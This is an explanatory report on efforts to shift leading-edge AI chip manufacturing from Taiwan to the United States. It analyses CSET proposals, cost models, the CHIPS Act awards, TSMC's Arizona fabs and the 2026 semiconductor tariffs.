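# Moving advanced chip manufacturing out of Taiwan to secure the supply of AI computing power

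## What was proposed, and the concentration it was meant to reduce

Training and running large AI systems takes many specialised computer chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to the research group Epoch AI, and makes them primarily in Taiwan. American firms such as Nvidia and AMD design and sell such chips but own no factories that could make them. Taiwan is in an earthquake zone, and the People's Republic of China claims it as its territory. Since the start of the 2020s, the United States has tried to bring some of this manufacturing onto its own soil, mainly with subsidies.

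Two analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, made an early and detailed case for moving advanced chip manufacturing out of Taiwan. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), Saif M. Khan recommended that the US government help pay for new chip factories. In *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), Will Hunt worked out which factories it should subsidize.

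### Making an AI chip

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) divides production into three stages: design, fabrication, and assembly, testing and packaging. Designers use software to work out the circuits and then a physical layout for billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. They tailor this work to one particular factory's process. The factory, or fab, gives designers a "process design kit" with the information they need and receives detailed layout files in return, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A firm that loses its usual fab therefore cannot simply send the same files to another, and designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer.

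Fabrication builds circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, one layer at a time. Machines deposit a film of material and coat it with a light-sensitive substance called photoresist. A lithography tool then shines light through a patterned plate to dissolve parts of the photoresist, and etching tools carve the exposed pattern into the film below. The fab strips away the remaining photoresist, flattens the surface and starts on the next of what may be dozens of layers. The work is done in clean rooms because a speck of dust can spoil it. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) describes design as mainly intellectual work and fabrication as physical work, done in plants that can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build.

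In the last stage, workers and machines cut the wafer into separate chips, then mount, enclose and test them. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips, made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, that sit beside it in the same package. Firms long treated packaging as cheap, labour-intensive work and sent it to developing countries. Khan and his co-authors explain that packaging has become more important because transistor density has grown much faster than the density of the connections between logic and memory, so the traffic between the two now limits performance.

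Each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, is labelled in nanometres (nm). The 7 nm node arrived in 2018 and the 5 nm node in 2020, and each new node roughly doubles transistor density. The labels are not equivalent across companies. For example, Khan and colleagues rated Intel's 10 nm chips as competitive with TSMC's 7 nm chips.

### Why only three firms stayed near the front

Some companies, such as Intel, have traditionally designed chips and made them in their own fabs. Fabless firms design and sell chips but pay specialist manufacturers, called foundries, to make them. A foundry can pool orders from many customers, which matters because plants are so expensive. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research institute, puts the cost of an advanced fab at $10–20 billion and that of a single lithography machine of the newest type at more than $400 million. Only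 a company with very large sales can spread these costs over enough wafers, and it has to spend the money again every few years.

The leader's profits then pay for the next node. TSMC held 54 percent of the logic foundry market in 2019, according to Khan, Mann and Peterson, and its revenue per wafer was rising while that of GlobalFoundries, UMC and China's SMIC fell. GlobalFoundries, the largest operator of foundries in the United States, announced in 2018 that it would not go below 12 nm. A Hoover Institution review conducted after 2022 found that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips below 10 nm at commercial scale. In April 2024 Intel ranked third among them and made no 3 nm chips, the most advanced at the time, according to the journal American Affairs.

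Staying behind is especially costly for AI. CSET's April 2020 report *AI Chips* estimated that running the same AI application on older AI chips or on general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more. The extra cost depends heavily on how far behind a chip is. In Khan's 2021 brief, chips one node older than 5 nm are less than twice as costly to use, while those just older than 28 nm are thirteen times as costly.

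### Khan's argument for subsidised fabs

Khan had written about AI chips before he wrote about American fabs. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies* (2019) he argued that advanced AI depends on specialised chips and that no country, the United States included, could make the leading ones with a purely domestic supply chain. The remedy he discussed there was export controls on lithography equipment bound for China. Subsidies for fabs entered in January 2021, and the reasoning behind them comes down to four premises:

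1. Artificial intelligence and advanced weapons need state-of-the-art logic chips if anyone is to develop and field them at reasonable cost.
2. The United States has no state-of-the-art foundry, so fabless firms such as Nvidia and AMD, and the Department of Defense, must go abroad for such chips.
3. Foreign fabs may be out of reach in a crisis, and a foreign government could have chips altered to spy on or disrupt their users.
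4. A fab costs more to own in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore or China, so companies build elsewhere.

Khan concluded that the US government should offer chipmakers grants and refundable tax credits (paid in cash even when a company owes no tax) to help build and equip fabs. He wanted the money to favour foundries over fabs that serve only their owner.

The premise about need is stronger for AI than for defence. Hunt points out that virtually all military technologies, from vehicles to weapons systems, depend on older logic and analog chips, which are cheaper and hardier than the newest ones. Data centres and supercomputers cannot rely on older chips in the same way. In 2021 the United States had no advanced foundry. Intel ran advanced fabs there, but used them largely to make chips of its own design.

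The risk of tampering is a weaker reason for the proposal than the risk of a cut in supply. The Pentagon already had a programme for buying chips from vetted domestic foundries, but those foundries fell behind the leading edge because the government buys too few chips to cover the cost of keeping up. Hunt adds that a trusted employee in a secure plant can still sabotage a chip, and that the Pentagon had begun to shift towards treating every chip as suspect and testing it. In his brief, he leaves tampering aside and argues from supply alone.

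### What else Khan's brief recommends

Most of *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* concerns export controls on China, and only a small part covers fab subsidies. Khan feared that Chinese state subsidies, which he put at about $15 billion a year, would create a rival able to make the most advanced chips and would drive American and allied firms out of a market with room for only a few. He therefore proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands deny China the machines for advanced fabs. Chipmakers would then build the capacity the world needed in the United States and allied democracies instead.

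In this plan, Taiwan is an ally. The companies with fabs at 10 nm and below were based in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so the three governments could jointly decide who received the most advanced chips. A proposal to monitor sales of AI chips depends on the same leverage. Khan mentions foreign fabs that might be unreliable "in a crisis", but does not say what the crisis would be.

He also opposed tariffs imposed for economic reasons. His example was a 25 percent duty on chips made in American fabs, sent to China for packaging and shipped back to the United States. Such a tariff taxes the same manufacturing that a subsidy would support. He noted that yearly growth at the top American chip firms slowed from 10 percent to 1 percent in the months after the tariffs of July 2018, although the timing alone is weak evidence that the tariffs caused the slowdown.

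### How the case became one about Taiwan

Within weeks the argument had a wider audience. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018, wrote in its final report of March 2021 that the United States was "almost entirely reliant on foreign sources" for cutting-edge chips. American Compass (2022), a conservative think tank, later quoted the passage.

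In a comment that CSET (2021) submitted to the Commerce Department on 5 April 2021, Hunt and his colleague Remco Zwetsloot listed thirteen technologies in which a single foreign country dominates supply. Several shares were higher than Taiwan's 92 percent of logic chips below 10 nm. For example, the Netherlands had all of the most advanced lithography tools, and Japan all of the spin-coating tools. But they called Taiwan's position the greatest risk because of the political tension around the island. They recommended fully funding the grants that Congress had authorised under the CHIPS for America Act, with leading-edge logic fabs as the main target.

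Hunt's brief of January 2022 describes how natural disasters could disrupt chip production in Taiwan. The island lies on a fault line in the Pacific "Ring of Fire", fab equipment is highly sensitive to vibration, and Taiwan is so small that one disaster could threaten all of its fabs. An earthquake in September 1999 caused power cuts that closed the Hsinchu Science Park, the centre of the industry, for six days, and memory-chip prices tripled. In 2021 a drought forced the authorities to take emergency measures to secure water for TSMC.

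These events were short, and Taiwan's industry recovered from them, but Hunt expected that an invasion could permanently end trade with both Taiwan and China. He thought Beijing was unlikely to invade in order to capture the fabs, since fighting could damage them and the United States and its allies could cut off the tools and materials they need to run. But China had other reasons for wanting the island, and he judged that an invasion had become more likely, though he gave no probability. The case for fabs in America rests mostly on this judgement, because customers can use stockpiled chips to get through a six-day shutdown but not a permanent one.

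Supply could also be lost without an invasion. *After the CHIPS Act* (Kannan and Feldgoise, 2022), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raises the possibility of an embargo on Taiwan's chip exports and cites military drills as a sign that China was developing the means to impose one.

### How much of the capacity was in Taiwan

The published shares differ more than their frequent repetition suggests. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), writing for Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, put 92 percent of capacity below 10 nm in Taiwan and 8 percent in South Korea. Hunt counted only the 5 nm node, the newest in production in 2021, and gave Taiwan roughly 85 percent and South Korea 15 percent. Yet the detailed capacity figures at the back of his brief, from the industry database World Fab Forecast, lead to another result:

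| Location of 4–5 nm capacity, 2021 | Wafers per month (200 mm equivalent) | Wafers per month (300 mm) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 360,000 | 160,000 | 67% |
| South Korea | 168,750 | 75,000 | 31% |
| Europe and Middle East | 10,125 | 4,500 | 2% |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 538,875 | 239,500 | 100% |

Hunt lists capacity as if all wafers were 200 mm across. Leading-edge fabs use 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so dividing by 2.25 gives the actual number of wafers and leaves the shares unchanged. The European entry is a line at IMEC, a research institute that does not supply chips commercially. Without it, Taiwan's share rises only to 68 percent. Adding the 6–7 nm lines, except Intel's, which were not yet in commercial use, brings Taiwan to 81 percent. This is still below Hunt's headline figure, and he does not explain the difference. Kannan and Feldgoise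 use 67 percent, but they took it from Hunt's table, so it does not independently confirm his figure.

This report therefore needs both of Hunt's figures, but the choice between them matters less for AI than it seems. Capacity in South Korea helps an American designer only if its chips can be made there. Hunt warns that TSMC, Samsung and Intel fabs cannot replace one another quickly enough during a shortage, and Nvidia's dependence on TSMC was closer to total than any national share of wafers would indicate. Hunt also notes that the US figure of zero would be substantial if "leading edge" included Intel's best chips, which were then about one generation behind.

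### Onshoring, allies or self-sufficiency

A government worried about Taiwan could build fabs at home (onshoring), spread them over several friendly countries (allied diversification), or try to carry out every production step domestically. None of these papers favoured full self-sufficiency. Khan called it "incredibly difficult and costly for any country". Varas and colleagues estimated that meeting all American chip consumption from domestic plants would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, including over $400 billion in government incentives. They preferred a $50 billion programme and a wider spread of sites, with enough leading-edge capacity in the United States for defence, aerospace and critical infrastructure. The Semiconductor Industry Association represents companies that stood to receive such money, so its support for subsidies should be treated with caution. That interest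 gives little reason to doubt its rejection of full self-sufficiency, which would have brought far larger subsidies.

Khan's position combined the other two. He wanted incentives for fabs in the United States, but his general aim was to keep advanced production on American "and allied" shores, which in 2021 included Taiwan's. Hunt's proposal varied by type of chip. He wanted the United States to make enough leading-edge logic to meet all American demand through 2027, which he took to mean two new fabs for TSMC and one each for Samsung and Intel, followed by one large memory fab. He wanted Germany, Japan and South Korea to help make legacy logic, which he defined as anything older than 16 nm.

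There is a reasonable argument for relying on allies for leading-edge chips as well. Kannan and Feldgoise warned that friendly governments bidding against each other for the same few companies would overspend and duplicate capacity, and they urged joint investment plans. The Hoover Institution likewise advised buying chips from reliable partners and named Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. But including Taiwan does not protect against losing its supply, Japan also has earthquakes, and South Korea borders North Korea. Allies may also keep scarce chips for themselves, just as Kannan and Feldgoise worried that the United States might favour its own customers in a shortage at its allies' expense.

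Under Hunt's onshoring proposal, American fabs would still have depended on Dutch lithography machines and Japanese photoresists. The proposal dealt mostly with wafer fabrication. Hunt left advanced packaging to other CSET research, though he asked Congress to ensure that the country had some packaging capacity.

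## Forecasts of cost and feasibility, and the subsidies based on them

Hunt's plan for four American fabs relies on cost estimates from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a trade association whose members account for nearly 95 percent of US semiconductor sales. BCG and SIA published the estimates in September 2020, while Congress was considering subsidies.

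### The cost model

Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Government Incentives and US Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, compared the total cost of owning the same fab in different countries. This cost includes land, buildings, equipment and ten years of running costs, minus government incentives. They calculated it for three model fabs, which make 5 nm logic chips, flash memory and 65 nm analog chips. The logic fab begins processing 35,000 wafers per month and costs about $20 billion to build and equip.

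Varas and colleagues estimated that an American fab cost 25 to 30 percent more to own than one in Taiwan or Singapore, and about 50 percent more than one in China. They attributed 40 to 70 percent of the gap to government incentives, 15 to 40 percent to labour and utilities, and 15 to 20 percent to capital spending. So if a fab costs $100 to own in Taiwan and $130 in the United States, Taiwan's larger incentives account for $12 to $21 of the extra $30. American incentives, mostly from states and cities, covered 10 to 15 percent of a fab's gross cost, compared with 25 to 30 percent in Taiwan and South Korea.

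The model then predicts where companies will build. Varas and colleagues expected world capacity to grow from 19.0 million to 29.7 million wafers per month (200 mm equivalent) between 2020 and 2030. Companies had already planned about half of the increase, and only 6 percent of that half was going to the United States. For the rest, the model ranks countries by cost. Varas and colleagues assumed that American fabs could cost 5 to 10 percent more than Asian ones and still attract investment, because the United States has skilled workers, existing plants and strong protection of intellectual property. Their survey evidence for those advantages came from six SIA member companies.

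| New federal programme | New US fabs by 2030 | US share of capacity not yet planned | US share of world capacity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 6% | about 10% |
| $20 billion | 14 | 14% | about 12% |
| $50 billion | 19 | 24% | 13–14% |

Spending $50 billion would raise the US share of world capacity by only 1 to 2 percentage points from its 2020 level of 12 percent, or by 3 to 4 points compared with no programme. Both gains look small because the rest of the world is building too. With the money, the United States would add about 1.6 million wafers per month to its existing 2.3 million, an increase of about 70 percent, while world capacity grew by 56 percent.

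The US share of world chip manufacturing capacity is a poor guide to AI compute because it counts a wafer of power electronics for cars the same as a wafer of AI processors. Two logic fabs of the modeled size would add about half a percentage point to that share in 2030, but Hunt calculated that two such fabs could meet all American demand for a new node.

Two of the report's four authors worked for SIA, whose members stood to gain from subsidies. Varas and colleagues wrote that they were making no policy recommendations, but SIA (2020) summarised the report as finding that the government "must invest boldly" in manufacturing incentives. The estimates of foreign subsidies matter most here, and outsiders can hardly check them. Hunt considered SIA's figures the most credible available, but noted that some people in the industry disputed them.

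BCG later wrote, in *Navigating the Semiconductor Manufacturing Costs*, that fab economics had "materially shifted" since 2020. Its next joint forecast with SIA, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), nevertheless gave almost the same result as the 2020 model. It projects that the US share will rise from 10 percent in 2022 to 14 percent in 2032, according to an SIA release reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki. The agreement is weak support for the 2020 model, because both forecasts come from the same two organisations.

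### Hunt's calculation

Hunt kept the model fab of 35,000 wafers per month and took its cost from BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, the 2021 report written with SIA. He then worked out how many such fabs the United States would need for the 3 nm and 2 nm nodes:

1. TSMC had added about 250,000 wafers per month over four years, split evenly between 7 nm and 5 nm. Hunt assumed that TSMC makes half of all leading-edge chips, so the whole world needs about 250,000 wafers per month for each new node.
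2. He let this demand grow by 5 percent a year, which gives 276,000 for 3 nm in 2023 and 303,000 for 2 nm in 2025.
3. He assumed that the United States consumes a quarter of the total: 69,000 and 76,000.
4. Dividing by 35,000 gives 2.0 fabs for 3 nm and 2.2 for 2 nm.
5. He put the capital cost of one fab at $24 billion for 3 nm and $32 billion for 2 nm. The government would have to contribute about a fifth, or $5 billion and $6 billion.
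6. The incentives therefore come to $10 billion for 3 nm and $13 billion for 2 nm, or $23 billion for about four fabs.

To divide the four fabs among companies, Hunt estimated who makes the processors in devices sold in the United States each year:

| Chipmaker | Smartphones | Tablets | PCs, consoles and servers | Share of all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 0 | 0 | 66 million | 25% |
| Samsung | 35 million | 18 million | 0 | 20% |
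| TSMC | 70 million | 22 million | 54 million | 55% |

Rounded to whole fabs, the split is one for Intel, one for Samsung and two for TSMC. Intel believed its share was higher. Hunt replied that giving Intel two fabs and TSMC one would leave the country dependent on Taiwan for half of its TSMC-made chips.

### Where the calculation is weak

Hunt's method does not count AI accelerators separately. They could be included only as part of servers, which make up about 3 million of the 265 million units. The method counts every unit equally, but a large AI processor takes up several times the wafer area of a phone chip, so unit counts understate demand from data centres. Hunt's brief appeared ten months before ChatGPT, and his 5 percent growth rate matches the growth of the whole semiconductor market in 2020.

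The assumption that America consumes a quarter of leading-edge chips is based on an estimate of its share of all chips by revenue. Hunt acknowledged that the true figure could be higher or lower. For AI chips, a quarter is probably too low, because the largest buyers of accelerators are American cloud companies. If the United States instead needed half of the world's 2 nm wafers, it would require 4.3 fabs and $26 billion in incentives for that node alone, more than Hunt's total for both nodes.

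AI also shifts demand towards TSMC, and Intel has moved part of its own production there too. According to *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis*, in American Affairs, outside fabs made roughly 30 percent of the silicon in Intel's chips in April 2024, and TSMC made the leading-edge silicon in all of Intel's most advanced processors and AI accelerators. Hunt's 25 percent figure for Intel counts Intel-branded chips and assumes that Intel's fabs make them.

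By Hunt's own numbers, four fabs would make enough wafers to meet 100 percent of total demand, as he claims, but they would not fully serve each company's customers. The three companies' fabs are not interchangeable, and with two fabs per node, Intel and Samsung would each produce chips at only one of the two nodes.

The fabs may also be too small to run cheaply. American Affairs reports that TSMC's four "giga-fabs", which can each start more than 100,000 wafers per month, are all in Taiwan, and that TSMC describes their operating costs as low. A large fab can keep spare machines to cover breakdowns. In a small one, the failure of a single lithography tool can hold up the whole line, and a one-off construction grant does not remove that disadvantage.

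Hunt also acknowledged that a 3 nm plant funded in 2022 would no longer be at the leading edge when it opened, because fabs take two to four years to build and bring to full capacity. He called his cost figures a lower bound and estimated that the next node, expected in 2028, would need more than $21 billion in further incentives.

### What Congress enacted

In August 2022, Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which appropriated $52.7 billion for semiconductors. Kannan and Feldgoise list $39 billion of this for manufacturing incentives and $11 billion for research and development. The government may use up to $6 billion of the money to support as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees (Karsten and Koslosky 2026, *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*).

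The Act also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing, which Congress raised to 35 percent in July 2025. Hunt did not include the credit in his calculation, and it can be worth more than the grants. If all spending on his $24 billion fab qualified, the credit would be $6 billion at the original rate and $8.4 billion at the new one, compared with the $5 billion he thought necessary. The credit has no overall budget and any eligible company can claim it, but under the 2022 law it covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026.

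Companies that accept grants cannot substantially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. The Commerce Department's rules limit expansion to 5 percent of an existing plant's capacity, or 10 percent for older types of chip. This affects Samsung and TSMC, two of the main recipients, because both run plants in China.

### The awards, and Intel's shares

The Commerce Department signed its final agreements with the three leading logic manufacturers in November and December 2024. Compared with Hunt's plan, Intel received more and TSMC much less:

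| Company | Fabs in Hunt's plan | Incentives in Hunt's plan | Final grant | Share of the three grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 1 | $5–6 billion | $7.86 billion | 41% |
| Samsung | 1 | $5–6 billion | $4.75 billion | 25% |
| TSMC | 2 | $10–12 billion | $6.6 billion | 34% |

Intel also won up to $3 billion to make chips for the Defense Department in a "secure enclave", which brings its share close to half. TSMC's agreement also included up to $5 billion in loans. Its grant was about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to spend on three Arizona fabs. That was half the proportion Hunt had assumed, but the tax credit was worth more than the difference.

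This division looks wrong as a way to secure the supply of AI computing power, because the designers of AI chips depend mainly on TSMC. The best argument for it, from American Affairs, is that Intel is the only American company still making leading-edge logic chips, while TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan. A working Intel foundry would also give Nvidia, AMD and others a second supplier and weaken TSMC's power over prices. But these benefits depend on Intel attracting outside customers, and American Affairs acknowledges that Intel had not yet found enough of them.

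In August 2025 the Trump administration turned Intel's unpaid awards into a shareholding. The government took 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, about 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.9 billion. It had already promised all of this money to Intel, although Karsten and Koslosky call the investment "additional" to the company's earlier support. The unpaid part of the manufacturing grant provided $5.7 billion, and the secure enclave programme provided $3.2 billion. Intel had received the first $2.2 billion of the manufacturing grant before the deal.

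The conversion therefore gave Intel no more federal money than it was already due, and it left existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Intel did get the money sooner, because the revised agreement dropped the project milestones it previously had to reach before being paid, and it received the $5.7 billion that month. The government gained a financial interest in Intel's success but gave up some of its power to make payment depend on finished fabs. TSMC's award remained an ordinary grant, paid in stages, and the company had received $1.5 billion of it by the end of 2024.

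### Permits and workers

Analysts foresaw that construction time, as well as money, would be a constraint. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) used the World Fab Forecast database to measure the time from the start of construction to production at 635 new fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The average was 682 days overall, 584 in Japan, 620 in South Korea and 736 in the Americas. The average for American projects rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's was 642.

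VerWey attributed part of the American delay to environmental rules. Clean Air Act permits could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. If CHIPS grants counted as a "major federal action", fabs might also need a federal environmental review, and full impact statements had taken 4.5 years on average. He recommended issuing permits faster and making them more flexible. Intel already had a flexible permit in Oregon, which let it make 150 to 200 changes to equipment and processes without seeking new approval, as long as emissions stayed within an agreed limit.

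His data show that American fabs were slow to build, but not that permits were the cause. He counts from the start of construction, after most of the preliminary approvals, and leaves out extensions of existing fabs. His American average for the 2010s covers only 22 projects of different kinds. The warning about federal reviews was more specific, and Congress acted on it in October 2024 by exempting many CHIPS-funded projects from those reviews.

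Staffing is harder to secure through legislation. For their September 2026 study, Karsten and Koslosky reviewed earlier research, held a discussion with industry and government representatives in May 2025, and analysed 3,441 job advertisements from January 2023 to April 2025. They used a language model to remove general company descriptions from the advertisements, then selected them by employer, occupation and keywords for production steps. Most often, the advertisements were for engineers, followed by technicians and software developers.

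Forecasts of future need come from other sources and range from 70,000 to 120,000 additional jobs by 2032. The industry was already short of about 13,000 workers in 2022, including 7,000 engineers and 4,000 technicians and tradespeople. Participants in the 2025 discussion worried more about the supply of people with advanced degrees than about technicians, whom community colleges can train fairly quickly. International students made up six in ten advanced-degree graduates in the relevant fields in 2024, so immigration policy directly affects the supply. Engineers new to the industry typically need another one to two years of training.

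Training can run ahead of hiring, so a forecast of new jobs does not by itself predict a shortage of workers. More than 900 people completed a ten-day technician course in Arizona, designed with Intel and TSMC, but a sizable share of the graduates surveyed were still looking for work because employers had slowed recruitment. The job advertisements are least informative about the foreign firms, because TSMC and Samsung posted few that met the study's criteria. The sample mostly covers companies such as Intel, Micron, BAE Systems and Texas Instruments.

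### Targets, rival subsidies and the next round of funding

In a Carnegie paper published three months after the Act, Kannan and Feldgoise thought the government had not defined clearly enough what its spending should achieve. Its strategy included the goal of "long-term leadership" but no measurable target, so officials could not tell essential projects from unnecessary ones. Kannan and Feldgoise suggested targets such as the share of military or commercial electronics whose production would continue through a supply shock in East Asia. Officials could then test each investment against a simulated crisis.

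The Commerce Department's CHIPS Program Office answered part of this criticism in February 2023 by setting a goal of at least two new large clusters of leading-edge logic fabs by 2030, along with several high-volume advanced packaging plants. A year later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the investments would put the country on course to make about 20 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030. These targets measure how much the country can produce in normal times and do not specify how many AI processors, or chips for any other use, it must be able to finish without Taiwan.

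Kannan and Feldgoise feared a bidding war among allies, which chipmakers have reason to encourage. The companies call subsidies the most important factor in choosing a site, and they gain when governments worry about their chip supply. Hunt shared the concern about a bidding war but defended American incentives as a response to support that Asian governments were already giving. These two positions are compatible only if those governments accept limits on their own spending, and by late 2022 the allies had only committed to discussing the matter.

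Sources disagree less about the need for repeated funding. Kannan and Feldgoise warned that each new node might require another appropriation, and that voters might resist further payments to some of the world's most profitable companies. Raimondo said in 2024 that she expected a second CHIPS Act to be necessary, and American Affairs calls the first a "stopgap" for the same reason. Hunt hoped that early plants would attract suppliers and engineers, which would help keep later investment in the country. But he expected the incentive for a single leading-edge fab to exceed $10 billion within ten years, so Congress would have to spend more on the next round even if the first succeeded.

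## What the fabs built since 2020 show

TSMC has pledged far more U.S. fabs than the two that Hunt wanted it to build, but only one was making chips by December 2026.

### TSMC Arizona, from $12 billion to $265 billion

In May 2020, before Congress had authorised any CHIPS grants, TSMC announced a 5 nm foundry in Phoenix. It planned to spend $12 billion on the plant by 2029. The plant was to process 20,000 wafers per month from 2024, a fifth of the capacity of the smallest "giga-fab" in Taiwan.

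In December 2022, four months after the CHIPS Act passed, TSMC raised the budget to $40 billion. It switched the first fab to 4 nm, an improved version of the 5 nm process, and added a second that would make 3 nm chips from 2026. In July 2023, Mark Liu, the company's chairman at the time, said 4 nm production would be delayed until 2025 because there were too few skilled workers to install the equipment. In January 2024, he said the second fab would be delayed until 2027 or 2028. TSMC announced a third fab in April 2024, along with a preliminary CHIPS award, and raised its pledge to $65 billion.

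The 4 nm fab began high-volume production ahead of its revised schedule. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) dates the start to late 2024, the year originally planned. Construction began in 2021, so the project took about three and a half years, a year longer than VerWey's average for American fabs in the 2010s.

The 3 nm fab is taking longer. On its October 2026 earnings call, TSMC scheduled the start of production for the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than its previous target but a year later than the 2022 plan (张, *台积电法说会*, Chinese transcript).

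The table separates what is operating from what TSMC has only promised. TSMC's A16 process follows 2 nm, and A14 follows A16.

| Arizona plant | Node | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building complete, equipment going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Under construction since April 2025 | By the end of the decade |
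| Fourth fab | 2 nm or newer | Early work since April 2026 | No public date |
| Fifth fab | 2 nm or newer | Ground broken on 4 December 2026 | No public date |
| Sixth fab | 2 nm or newer | Planned | No public date |
| Two packaging plants | n/a | Early work on one | Before 2029 for the first |
| Four or more further plants | 2 nm or newer, and packaging | Pledged in July 2026 | No public date |

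The goal for packaging comes from a TSMC executive whom *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* quotes.

The pledge rose by $100 billion in March 2025 and by another $100 billion in July 2026. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists four new wafer fabs under the latest increase, for a total of ten. But in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said he expected "probably" four or more plants and agreed that this number included packaging. TSMC's website lists six wafer fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre as "current plans", and describes the rest as an "intent".

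Wei declined to give a firm schedule for the new money, saying it would depend on the market and customer demand. The full $265 billion is more than four times what TSMC expects to invest worldwide in 2026. At the December groundbreaking, President Trump put the total at $365 billion, and the White House repeated that figure the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). TSMC said the total was still $265 billion.

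### What the Arizona chips cost

A new fab can lose money if its yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, is low. The Arizona Commerce Authority says yields at the 4 nm fab are comparable to those in Taiwan. The agency exists to promote investment in the state, but customers' behaviour supports its claim. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026, and AMD has validated server processors there. According to TSMC's accounts, the Arizona subsidiary lost about NT$14 billion (roughly $440 million) in 2024 and made a profit in each of the first three quarters of 2025.

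AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that her company pays more than 5 percent but less than 20 percent extra for chips made in Arizona. That is less than the gap in the cost of owning a fab, which Varas and colleagues estimated to be 25 to 30 percent higher in the United States than in Taiwan. The price gap can be smaller because TSMC can absorb part of the extra cost.

The extra costs that TSMC absorbs reduce its gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs. In 张's transcript, TSMC expects new overseas fabs to lower the margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years, as more American fabs start up. TSMC's 2026 sales should be about $176 billion, so a 2-point drop would be about $3.5 billion a year. On the same sales, a drop of 3 to 4 points would be $5 billion to $7 billion a year, so TSMC would lose roughly as much each year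 as its entire CHIPS grant.

The margin figures do not reveal how much more an Arizona wafer costs, because the answer depends on how much the overseas fabs sell:

*loss of margin = overseas share of sales × (margin in Taiwan − margin overseas)*

Suppose the company's overall margin is 66 percent and would be 68 percent without the overseas fabs. If those fabs bring in a fifth of sales, their own margin is 58 percent. Each dollar of their sales then costs 42 cents to produce, compared with 32 cents in Taiwan. This is 31 percent more, close to the 2020 forecast. If they bring in only a tenth of sales, the cost is 52 cents, or 63 percent more than in Taiwan.

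Even with the right share, the result would test the forecast only roughly. The overseas total mixes Arizona with a plant in Japan that makes much older chips. New fabs also look expensive at first, because TSMC writes off its equipment over about five years, whereas Varas and colleagues spread the cost over ten. Subsidies make the fabs look cheaper by lowering the recorded cost of buildings and machines. The Arizona subsidiary's profit is a weak guide too, because it depends on the prices that one part of TSMC charges another.

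TSMC can afford the expense. Its gross margin, with the overseas fabs included, rose from 59.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025), to 66.4 percent a year later. Starting up the 2 nm node in Taiwan is lowering gross margin by 3 to 4 points in the second half of 2026, more than all the overseas fabs combined. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, attributes the company's growing bargaining power to its lead in technology and scale. A foundry without that power might be unable to charge extra for American wafers, so TSMC's results are weak evidence of whether Intel or Samsung could profit from the same investment.

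### Tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

The second Trump administration supplemented the subsidies with the threat of tariffs. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that endanger national security after the Commerce Department investigates them. The department opened an investigation into semiconductors in April 2025. In August, Trump spoke of a 100 percent tariff, with an exemption for companies that build in the United States.

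The tariff that took effect in January 2026 was much narrower. It charges 25 percent on logic chips within certain bands of performance and memory bandwidth, which cover AI accelerators (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). Seven exceptions apply, including one for chips bound for American data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that this exception let $143.2 billion worth of processing units enter the country almost untaxed in the first half of 2026. At the full rate, the duty on those imports would have been up to $36 billion.

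In the same month, the United States and Taiwan agreed on how the exemptions would work for Taiwanese firms. While a company is building American capacity, it may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. A firm building a fab for 30,000 wafers per month could import the equivalent of 75,000 wafers per month duty-free during construction and 45,000 afterwards. The larger allowance during construction gives companies an incentive to always have another fab under way.

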